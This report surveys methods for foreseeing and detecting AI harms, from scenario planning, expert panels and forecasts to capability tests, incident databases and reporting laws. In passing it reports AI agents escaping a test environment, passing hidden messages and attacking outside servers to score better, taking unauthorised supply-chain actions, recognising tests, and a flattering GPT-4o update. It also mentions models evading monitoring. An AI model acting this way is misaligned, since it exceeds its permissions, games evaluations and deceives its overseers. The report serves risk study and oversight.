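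## Foreseeing harms by scenarios, expert panels and forecasts

OpenAI's search for "unknown unknowns" in 2023 was a kind of horizon scanning, which governments and large companies had been doing for decades. Horizon scanning is the least structured of several methods that rely on people's judgement because there is nothing to measure yet.

### Early signs, stories and "what if" questions

In horizon scanning, a team first chooses a subject and a period, such as AI in schools over the next ten years. Its members collect early signs of change from research papers, patents, court cases, incident reports and internet forums. They discard old or trivial items, and experts score the rest by how new, likely and serious they look. The team publishes a short list and starts again a year later.

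This method is good for finding harms that some people already know about but regulators don't, as with sexual deepfakes. It can't find a harm that has left no sign yet, and its scores are too rough to use as probabilities. It also turns up far too many signs. The important ones look obvious afterwards, mainly because people have forgotten the hundreds that weren't followed by any harm.

Scenario planning starts from a decision. Suppose a health ministry is considering whether to pay for companion chatbots for lonely old people. Its planners pick the two uncertainties that matter most, perhaps whether users drop their human friends and whether the maker earns its money from advertising or a fixed fee. Two possible answers to each give four futures. The planners write a story for each, ask how the decision would turn out, and choose signs that would show which future is arriving. In the worst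 future, users drop their friends and the maker, funded by advertising, earns more the longer they talk, so the ministry might insist on a fixed fee. Shell made the method famous in the early 1970s, when its planners considered an interruption in oil supplies before the 1973 crisis.

Scenarios can improve a plan even if nobody knows how likely they are. But people find a detailed story easier to believe than a vague one, even though every added detail makes the story less likely to come true.

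Structured hazard analysis suits a system that can be drawn as a diagram. Chemical engineers developed a well-known version in the 1960s. They take each pipe, pump and valve in turn, write down what it should do, and go through a fixed list of questions, such as what would happen if nothing flowed, too much flowed, the flow reversed, or the pipe contained something else. For each plausible problem, they record the cause, the consequence and any safeguard. Because the list is fixed, people ask questions that would otherwise seem too silly to raise.

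The table applies the method to the test environment that OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, with the benefit of hindsight.

| Part of the system | What it should do | What if...? | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service for installing software | Deliver software to agents | It carries something else | Agents exchange messages |
| The same service | Keep agents off the internet | Traffic gets through | Agents reach other companies' servers |
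| A test task | Have a solution | It has none | Agents look for another way to score |
| A security alert | Make staff stop the test | Staff see it and carry on | Agents get more time |

A team could have asked all four questions without knowing about the flaw in the service. The method is much weaker for gradual harms, because nobody can draw an economy or a friendship as a set of parts with one job each.

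### Dark speculation

None of these methods produces a figure that a regulator could compare with the cost of acting. Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to get one, which they call dark speculation. It combines scenarios with underwriting, in which insurers estimate how often a loss will happen and how large it will be.

Work on dark speculation sorts harmful events into those people have observed, those they have imagined but not yet seen, and those nobody has imagined. Given enough time, every possible disaster would happen, and people would learn of it that way. Dark speculation is meant to get more of these disasters written down before they happen. It is also meant to counter what the essayist Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

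It is modelled on an exercise the US Treasury runs for terrorism insurance. In its 2024 request for data, the Treasury asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb had gone off at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023. In the scenario, the bomb held 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, and the wind carried the caesium about ten kilometres north-east. Insurers had to estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. No such attack had ever happened anywhere, but because the scenario fixed the place, time and wind, insurers could look up which buildings they covered and how many people worked in them.

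The Treasury mainly wanted to know the losses. Carpenter and colleagues would ask for the probability as well, and would repeat the exercise for AI:

1. An agency writes one detailed story of a catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates its probability over a given period, and the loss if it happens.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for events that have really occurred.
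4. The agency pools the estimates into a total.
5. It publishes the story and the figures.
6. It writes a new story, and the round repeats.

The mathematics comes from insurance. In a compound Poisson process, disasters arrive at random but at a steady average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. The total loss X over a period of t years is the sum of the losses Z from however many disasters, N(t), happen in that time:

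X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + ... + Z_N(t)

If the size of each loss doesn't depend on how many disasters there are, the average works out simply:

expected loss per year = average number of events per year × average loss per event

In an invented example, small AI failures happen twice a year and cost $50 million each. Someone then writes a scenario about a far larger failure, which underwriters expect once in a hundred years at a cost of $50 billion.

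| Events | Number per year | Average loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 2 | $50 million | $100 million |
| Imagined | 0.01 | $50 billion | $500 million |
| Unimagined | Unknown | Unknown | Not counted |

An analyst who uses only past events gets $100 million, a sixth of the $600 million total for the first two rows. Waiting twenty years for more data would probably not correct the mistake, since there is about an 82% chance that the larger failure would not occur in that time. Neither total includes whatever belongs in the last row.

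The $600 million is also much less certain than it looks, because most of it depends on the underwriters' judgement of how often the large failure would happen. The total would be $150 million if they had expected it once in a thousand years, and $5.1 billion if they had expected it once in ten.

Carpenter and colleagues prove that an analyst who doesn't speculate will underestimate the expected loss. If that analyst would have noticed a fraction π of the imagined risk anyway, the shortfall is (1 − π) times the expected loss from imagined events. In their example, π is one fifth and the shortfall is $400 million. But this shortfall is relative to the speculators' own estimate, not the true expected loss, so the proof shows only that leaving a positive number out of a sum makes the sum smaller. Whether the number should be included depends on how accurate the underwriters are. The model assumes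 that their errors average out to zero, but underwriters who read the same newspapers may well all be wrong in the same direction.

The chance of that exact bomb going off on that street corner in Atlanta, at that hour and in that wind, is practically zero. An underwriter therefore has to decide which other attacks the scenario represents, such as any radioactive bomb in any American city, and estimate the probability of the whole group. Carpenter and colleagues do not say which details of the scenario matter in defining that group.

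#### Why the writers and the underwriters stay apart

People who spend weeks writing a catastrophe scenario may come to think it likely. A frightening story could then push the estimated total past the point at which a regulator would ban or delay a technology, even if the event is nearly impossible. This risk is greatest in the early rounds, when there are few other stories to balance it. Underwriters who did not help write the story can more easily say that it is horrifying but has almost no chance of happening.

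Separating the underwriters from the writers achieves little unless the underwriters are calmer. Carpenter and colleagues model the favourable case by assuming that the underwriters' estimates become more careful as the story becomes more extreme. If the underwriters are as frightened as the writers, an analyst who had never heard the story might do better.

Carpenter and colleagues want each scenario to include a point where somebody could have acted differently and stopped the disaster, which also makes a good scenario useful whatever its probability. In one of their examples, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and spreads it in New York subway cars. The model's developer could notice the request, a laboratory could notice the missing supplies, and the transit authority could warn passengers. Officials can prepare all three responses without agreeing on whether the attack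 has a 1% or a 0.01% chance.

Publishing the stories is risky because criminals can read them. AI systems can too, and one might avoid detection by causing a harm that no published story describes. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private, which would make it harder for outsiders to check the work. Their paper proposes the method without testing it on AI, and they say the best way to find out whether it is useless is to try it.

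### What 272 experts expected

A Delphi panel asks experts for their judgement directly, without using a scenario. Each expert answers the same questions anonymously and gives reasons. Everyone then sees the group's answers and reasons and can revise their own, usually over two or three rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with prominent experts. The rounds remove disagreements that came only from reading a definition differently, but leave the substantive ones.

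Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran such a panel on AI between September and November 2025. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom finished all three rounds. The panel considered 24 risks, and the experts rated only those they claimed to know about, except in a final question about their main worries. The number who claimed expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems that nobody can explain.

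For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy. The organisers then averaged the points across the panel.

The experts did this for two cases. In the "business as usual" case, governments and organisations carry on as they are and add no new safeguards against AI risks. In the other, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The organisers deliberately kept that phrase vague, so different experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

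| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model capabilities | about 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | about 17% | 7% |

Under business as usual, the average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Even with pragmatic efforts, the average was still 5% or more for all 24, and above 10% for five (the top three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment).

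Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates for the 18 risks as if the risks were independent, which would give at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030. They did not ask for a joint probability, and the risks are probably correlated. The same event can also count under more than one risk. If AI helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, that could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon.

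Expected numbers can be added even when risks are correlated. The panel put eighteen risks at 10% or more and six at 5% or more, which implies that it expected about two of the 24 to turn catastrophic within five years. That seems high. The two thresholds for catastrophe, $100 billion in damage and a million deaths, are very far apart, and many experts may have been thinking of the first and not the second. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot, because some of the risks already do more damage than that every year.

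The panel may also be more worried than other informed people, because its members specialise in AI risk and some volunteered. Forecasters in earlier tournaments put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they counted only disasters that killed roughly 800 million people. The different definitions explain an unknown part of the gap between these estimates and the panel's.

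For unforeseen harms, the study's most important limit is that the questionnaire set the 24 risk categories in advance. A team that included some of the study's researchers had condensed them from 1,725 risks in 74 earlier lists. The experts could revise their ratings over three rounds, but the study produced no estimates for risks outside those categories. The rating scale also did not fit one of the categories, harm to AI systems themselves, because it measured harm only to people, property, institutions and the environment. Several experts said their ratings reflected confusion about the question.

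The severity scale may also have underrated slow harms. Overreliance on AI came eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, but only twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues think one possible reason is that the scale missed some of what the experts cared about, and they add that people may find it easier to picture a catastrophic cyberattack than a catastrophic drift in society. A regulator who used only the severity ranking would put overreliance near the bottom.

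### How AI forecasts have turned out

A panel's estimates are hard to check, but forecasters try to make theirs easy to check. They answer questions that have a deadline and a clear test, such as whether a model will score above 50% on a named exam by 31 December. They give probabilities, revise them as news comes in, and receive a score after the deadline. One common score is the square of the error, so a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. After a few hundred questions, the lowest average scores show who forecasts well.

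The best human forecasters, known as superforecasters, earned that reputation mostly by predicting politics and world events. A 2015 study found that they could predict events 300 days ahead about as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). That is still much shorter than the Delphi panel's five-year horizon.

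Forecasters have done badly on AI. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). By his account, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were the main group to overestimate progress, though not by much. What they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen months.

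| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026, on Todd's count |
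| AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026, and AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October |

Todd gives two reasons for underestimating the pace of AI progress. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether it would stay fast or slow down again, so Todd guessed a pace in between, but it stayed fast. Second, Todd misjudged how test scores rise. On a steady trend, a score that has just doubled from 2% to 4% is likely to double again, and going from 10% to 20% takes about as long as going from 2% to 4%.

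A scenario did better than most of the formal forecasts. *AI 2027*, which a group of forecasters published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might overtake people. Many readers thought it absurdly fast. By Todd's account, events have moved at 70–90% of its pace, and it underestimated the largest AI company's revenue in September 2026, guessing $38 billion a year against about $65 billion for Anthropic. This is some evidence that scenarios with dates and numbers are useful, though it is only one scenario, and its catastrophic events are set later.

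Todd has a stake in this assessment because he argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But the scores are public and the errors are large. Not every forecast was an underestimate, since most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have had no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

AI models have become good at forecasting. In the summer of 2026, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs by an average of 0.26 points per question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, finds this difference far too small to be meaningful. A year earlier, the gap was about 20 points. This progress could make forecasts cheap enough for a regulator to ask thousands of questions a week, though a person or program would still have to think of the right questions.

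### From capability to harm

Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI models would become more capable, but they were about right on the models' economic effects. People who underestimated capabilities therefore did not necessarily underestimate harms. Besides a capable model, harm requires someone who misuses it or fails to monitor it, a victim without defences, and often a good deal of time. The intrusion into Hugging Face, for example, required poor monitoring as well as capable agents.

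The record does affect when experts should expect harms. If an expert expected a harm in 2032 because models would not be good enough before then, and they are good enough now, the expert should choose an earlier date. Whether the probability should also rise depends on the defenders, who may have better models too but have lost several years of preparation. Superforecasters' low estimates of catastrophe are also less reassuring, at least where they assumed slow progress. Benchmark scores are little help in judging estimates that assumed governments and companies would respond in time.

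Harm forecasts are also much harder to score. Suppose two people put next year's chance of an AI-assisted pandemic at 1% and 0.1%. If there is no pandemic, their squared errors are 0.0001 and 0.000001. A government might spend ten times as much in response to the first estimate as to the second, but it would need centuries of results like this, or one pandemic, to learn which was more accurate.

We can still compare what people did and didn't foresee in particular cases. In September 2025, the experts on the Delphi panel read a definition of fraud and scams that mentioned using AI to create "humiliating or sexual imagery". Grok's editing feature came out a month after their last round. The harm had been foreseen, but it was listed as one example among several under an unlikely heading, and EU law still had no ban on it.

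The Hugging Face intrusion is closer to a harm that nobody foresaw. The same questionnaire had a category for risks from many agents interacting, and it mentioned collusion, but it did not predict that hundreds of agents would attack an outside company to get a better mark on a test. Staff at OpenAI had seen several of the warning signs by June 2026, but nobody seems to have connected them in time.

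## Detecting harms early by testing models and recording incidents

The OpenAI staff who noticed agents leaving messages in May and June 2026 did not need a forecast, because they observed the behavior directly. Several other ways of catching harms early also rely on observation. Developers and governments test what a model can do before release. After release, regulators and researchers collect reports of what went wrong, and companies study how people use their products.

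### How a dangerous-capability test works

Testers begin with a threat, such as a gang breaking into a hospital's computers, and look for the steps where most attackers fail today. They turn those steps into tasks with a clear pass or fail. The simplest cybersecurity tasks are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model has to find a weakness and retrieve a hidden string of characters, as in the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic started its cybersecurity tests in February 2025 with 40 of these puzzles.

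It would be too dangerous to test a model by having it make a dangerous pathogen, so biologists use substitutes. They may give the model written laboratory problems, or give novices a harmless lab task and let half of them use the model. If the novices who use the model do better than the rest, testers call the difference "uplift".

A model's score also depends on how hard the testers try. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that raising the limit on computing power let agents solve harder tasks and changed how fast frontier models seemed to be improving.

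The number of attempts matters too, because a criminal who can try thousands of times needs only a small chance of success on each try. To be 95% sure that a model's chance of success is below 1%, testers need about 300 failures in a row, which means about 300 days of testing if each attempt takes a day.

### Time horizons

A single pass or fail doesn't show how fast a threshold is approaching. For that, testers need a scale that runs from easy tasks to very hard ones, and METR uses human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task, lets the model try the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. The model's time horizon is the length of task at which its chance of success is 50%. In a simplified form, the curve is:

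P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs to complete a task, *h* is the horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is eight hours and *k* is 1, the model completes 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. The formula doesn't use the model's own working time.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, so that:

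growth after m months = 2^(m/3.6)

At that pace, the horizon would grow tenfold each year. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, it would reach about 270 hours after one year, or nearly seven working weeks, and about 2,700 hours after two, which is more than a working year. Making a law could plausibly take two years. The original AI Act took more than three, long enough at this pace for ten doublings, or a thousandfold rise.

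### How far to trust the projection

These results are very sensitive to the doubling time, and estimates of it keep changing. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and in December the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* gave roughly the same figure. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026. Two new models then did substantially better than either trend predicted. In January, METR (2026) similarly cut its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from about 165 days to 131.

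| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber tasks, November 2025 | 8 months | about 3 times | 8 times |
| AISI, cyber tasks, February 2026 | 4.7 months | about 6 times | about 34 times |
| METR, mostly software, January 2026 | 4.3 months | about 7 times | about 48 times |
| METR, mostly software, November 2026 | 3.6 months | about 10 times | about 100 times |

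A legislator planning in late 2025 from the first row would have expected much weaker models in 2027 than one using the last row. The pace might rise further, partly because AI now helps to build AI. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own models, though the public version of METR's analysis leaves out most of the reasoning. The pace could also fall, for example if money or chips ran short.

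The horizons are also uncertain, because testers have few very long tasks and often have to guess how long a person would need. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. But the 95% range for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's figure of 27 hours in November is close to Cotra's original forecast, though it comes from a different set of tasks.

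*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer, found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but hardly affected the doubling time. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which models reach a given level by only about four months.

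A better objection is that METR's tasks are unlike most real work. Companies can train models intensively on problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that the same might not be true in other areas. METR also asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

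OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. This implies a time horizon of roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's figure. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from such data that the benchmark charts badly mislead people about both the level and the growth of AI abilities.

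Naam is probably right about the level. The evidence on growth is more mixed. In March the same two success rates were 23% and 13%. With *k* at 1, the rise since then implies that the horizon roughly tripled in seven months, while METR's trend would give slightly less than a fourfold rise. Naam found much slower growth from June to October, using tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. If the trend in real work matched METR's, a ninefold gap would mean a delay of about a year.

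None of these figures measures harm. A model that can do 27 hours of accounting isn't dangerous for that reason, and tasks that take seconds can cause harm, as when Grok's users made humiliating pictures. Like the experts' forecasts, a horizon mainly helps to estimate when a harm that somebody has already described might become possible. For example, if an attack takes a skilled person about 200 hours, a regulator can estimate when models might manage it alone, then build a test for that attack.

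### Eight months of cyber tests

To test whether models can attack company networks, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must take over from start to finish. It uses them because capture-the-flag puzzles test one skill at a time, while a real attacker has to combine dozens of steps across several computers.

One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026). The network was small and poorly protected, with nobody defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*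 that in May a newer version did better on The Last Ones and also solved Cooling Tower, a range involving industrial equipment.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path for models to find, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that those two models had solved it.

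| Result published | Range | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence despite the small sample, because a model with a 78% success rate would succeed in all twelve only about 5% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

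Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, and AISI had to disable one of Windows' defences for technical reasons. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most organisations' networks today. A setup error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside, though Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that the models still had no login details.

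The setup error matters most, because it let the models skip a stage of the attack. But it doesn't explain why the Astra models succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could get into some British company networks without help.

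Other tests are still hard enough to measure further improvement. The security company Irregular set challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy ones and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

A test result on a company's own model gives regulators some warning, because the company can still restrict access. The warning period ends when somebody releases an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without safeguards. In 2026 AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The EU took longer than this four-to-seven-month lag to ban undressing tools. Haigh expects open models with abilities comparable to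 Astra's during 2027.

### What nobody thought to test

Somebody chose the target of each of these tests in advance, so the tests, like lists, can miss harms that nobody anticipated. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that a frontier model's abilities depend on its prompts, its tools and the other systems it works with. A tester can't try every combination of these. The paper also notes that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse a model. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that drew on more than 100 conference participants, adds that benchmarks do not capture the complexity of the real world.

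The test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion did not score whether agents attacked another company, and people learned about that behavior only by reviewing the agents' actions.

In open-ended testing, testers deliberately look for problems they did not anticipate. They may give experts a model and no fixed goal, or read long records of an agent's work for anything odd. In 2026, AISI was surprised to find that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later examined why one of the models, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people install. In September, within a few months of the initial finding, AISI published results from a new test that measures how often models carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks. GPT-6 Astra did so in simulations more often than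 earlier OpenAI models.

In April 2025, OpenAI missed a chance to learn from open-ended testing of an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The automated tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said that its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company later admitted that it had no pre-release test for flattery and should have listened to the testers.

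That decision looks worse in hindsight than it did then, because vague unease is hard to weigh against good scores. Open-ended testing also can't show that a model is safe, since a team that finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place. Open-ended testing is most useful for finding ideas for ordinary tests.

Models that recognise tests weaken all this evidence, as AISI saw when an agent in one of its sandboxes identified the institute by name.

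### Incident databases

After release, millions of people use a model in ways no tester thought of, and some of the resulting problems reach the news. Volunteers and researchers collect these cases in public databases. The AI Incident Database records harms and near misses, and a similar database, AIAAIC, also covers controversies. An entry usually describes what happened, which system was involved and who was harmed.

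*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that takes a description of a new product and searches for past incidents that might apply to it. Its collection, drawn from AIAAIC, has 346 incidents from May 2023 to October 2024 (about 19 a month) and 1,688 from the following twenty months (about 84 a month). But nobody can tell from the database whether the number rose because AI became more dangerous, more people used it, or journalists and researchers paid more attention.

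A past incident can be informative even if it comes from another industry. If a bank's chatbot invents a refund policy, a hospital planning a chatbot to answer questions about appointments should probably worry about invented instructions for patients, even though the two products have different users and data. Tang and colleagues found that their tool's original categories left out some of the facts that made past incidents relevant. Users wanted to compare things like existing safeguards and which vulnerable groups might be affected, so the researchers added 13 categories for such facts.

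Databases built from news reports also over-represent dramatic events. They record a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian the same week, but will probably never record a hundred thousand people each becoming slightly worse at their jobs.

### Legal duties to report

Companies know about many failures that never reach the news, so legislators have begun to require reports. Article 73 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to tell national authorities about any "serious incident". This includes a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. Companies usually have 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but only ten for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The first reports will probably not be due before the high-risk duties start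 in December 2027.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. In California, SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These incidents include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from one of the law's defined catastrophic risks. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to produce it.

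These rules work best when one system fails on one occasion. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the Commission's draft guidelines on Article 73 for assuming that every incident takes this form. Their example is German petrol stations, where pricing programs drove up prices by reacting to one another. Each program may have worked as its maker intended, leaving no company with a failure to report.

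Harm that builds up over many small steps causes a similar problem. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a state-linked group had used Claude for a large cyberattack by splitting the work into pieces that looked harmless. Fernández Ashman and colleagues argue that no single piece would clearly have been reportable under the draft.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidelines to cover harm from interactions and from many small events. That seems right, but a wider definition won't help if no company can see the whole pattern. A petrol station's software supplier sees only its own prices, so a competition authority or a drivers' club is more likely to notice the pattern. The paper therefore also asks that users, researchers and whistleblowers be able to report incidents, which the draft guidelines didn't provide for. SB 53 does require California to accept reports from the public,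 but only about the incidents it defines.

### How drug regulators find side effects

Medicine has collected outside reports for decades. In 1961 two doctors, William McBride in Australia and Widukind Lenz in Germany, independently connected the drug thalidomide with severe limb defects in babies. Britain responded in 1964 with the Yellow Card scheme, which lets doctors report suspected side effects without having to prove that the drug caused them. Patients can now use it too, and most rich countries have similar schemes.

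Regulators seldom know exactly how many people take a drug, so they compare reports about that drug with reports about others. In an invented example, a regulator has 1,000 reports about drug X, and 50 of them mention liver failure. Of the 99,000 reports about all other drugs, 990 mention it.

| | Reports | Mention liver failure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| All other drugs | 99,000 | 990 | 1% |

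If liver failure is five times as common in reports about drug X as in reports about other drugs, regulators say the drug has a proportional reporting ratio of five for liver failure. The ratio helps them decide what to investigate, but it doesn't show that the drug is to blame. Doctors may give the drug to people who already have liver disease, or may report more cases after a newspaper story. To investigate, staff can read the individual reports and check medical or insurance records, which, unlike the reports, show how many people took the drug.

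An AI regulator could copy much of this. It could accept reports from anyone, require each one to name the product and version, and compare chatbots. The comparison would reveal a chatbot that reinforces delusions much more often than its rivals. It would miss a harm that all chatbots cause about equally, because the ratio would be close to 1. Many cumulative harms may be of this kind.

Unusual harms are also easier to detect. Thalidomide caused birth defects that were otherwise so rare that individual doctors noticed a few cases. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common anyway, and it stayed on sale from 1999 until 2004, when a clinical trial led its maker to withdraw it. Loneliness and depression are common too, so a doctor who sees a depressed patient may not think to ask about chatbots.

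### Studying real conversations

Companies have something drug makers lack, which is a record of nearly every use of the product. Reading those records would be a gross invasion of privacy, so Anthropic developed a system called Clio, described in December 2024, that lets a model do the reading:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out names and other identifying details.
2. Software groups similar summaries.
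3. A model writes a title and description for each group, and the system drops groups that contain too few people.
4. Another check removes any private details that remain.

Staff see only the descriptions and the size of each group. Because nobody has to name the groups in advance, Clio can find uses that staff did not expect. In its work on emotional use, OpenAI has mainly used classifiers, programs that check each conversation for specified signs, such as a user who seems lonely. Classifiers give a steadier count from month to month, but they detect only those signs.

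Clio's privacy rules can also hide rare harms. If 30 people out of a million developed a new kind of delusion, the system might drop their group as too small. And both methods cover only conversations, so a company can see that someone talked for three hours at night, but not whether that person went to work the next morning.

Outsiders have less information. To learn what tasks people give to AI agents, AISI has analysed 177,000 tools that agents use, but a regulator who wants to know about private conversations mostly has to rely on what companies publish.

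### Emotional dependence on chatbots

People outside the companies noticed this harm first. In the 1970s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum was disturbed by how readily people confided in ELIZA, a simple program he had written. Modern chatbots made such attachments far easier to sustain. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority restricted Replika, a companion chatbot, partly because of the danger to children and emotionally fragile people. That August, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in a journal that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. He offered this as a hypothesis, without a series of patients to support it.

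Families and journalists reported the first widely known cases. In October 2024, a Florida mother sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. At the time, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published a large study of emotional use of chatbots.

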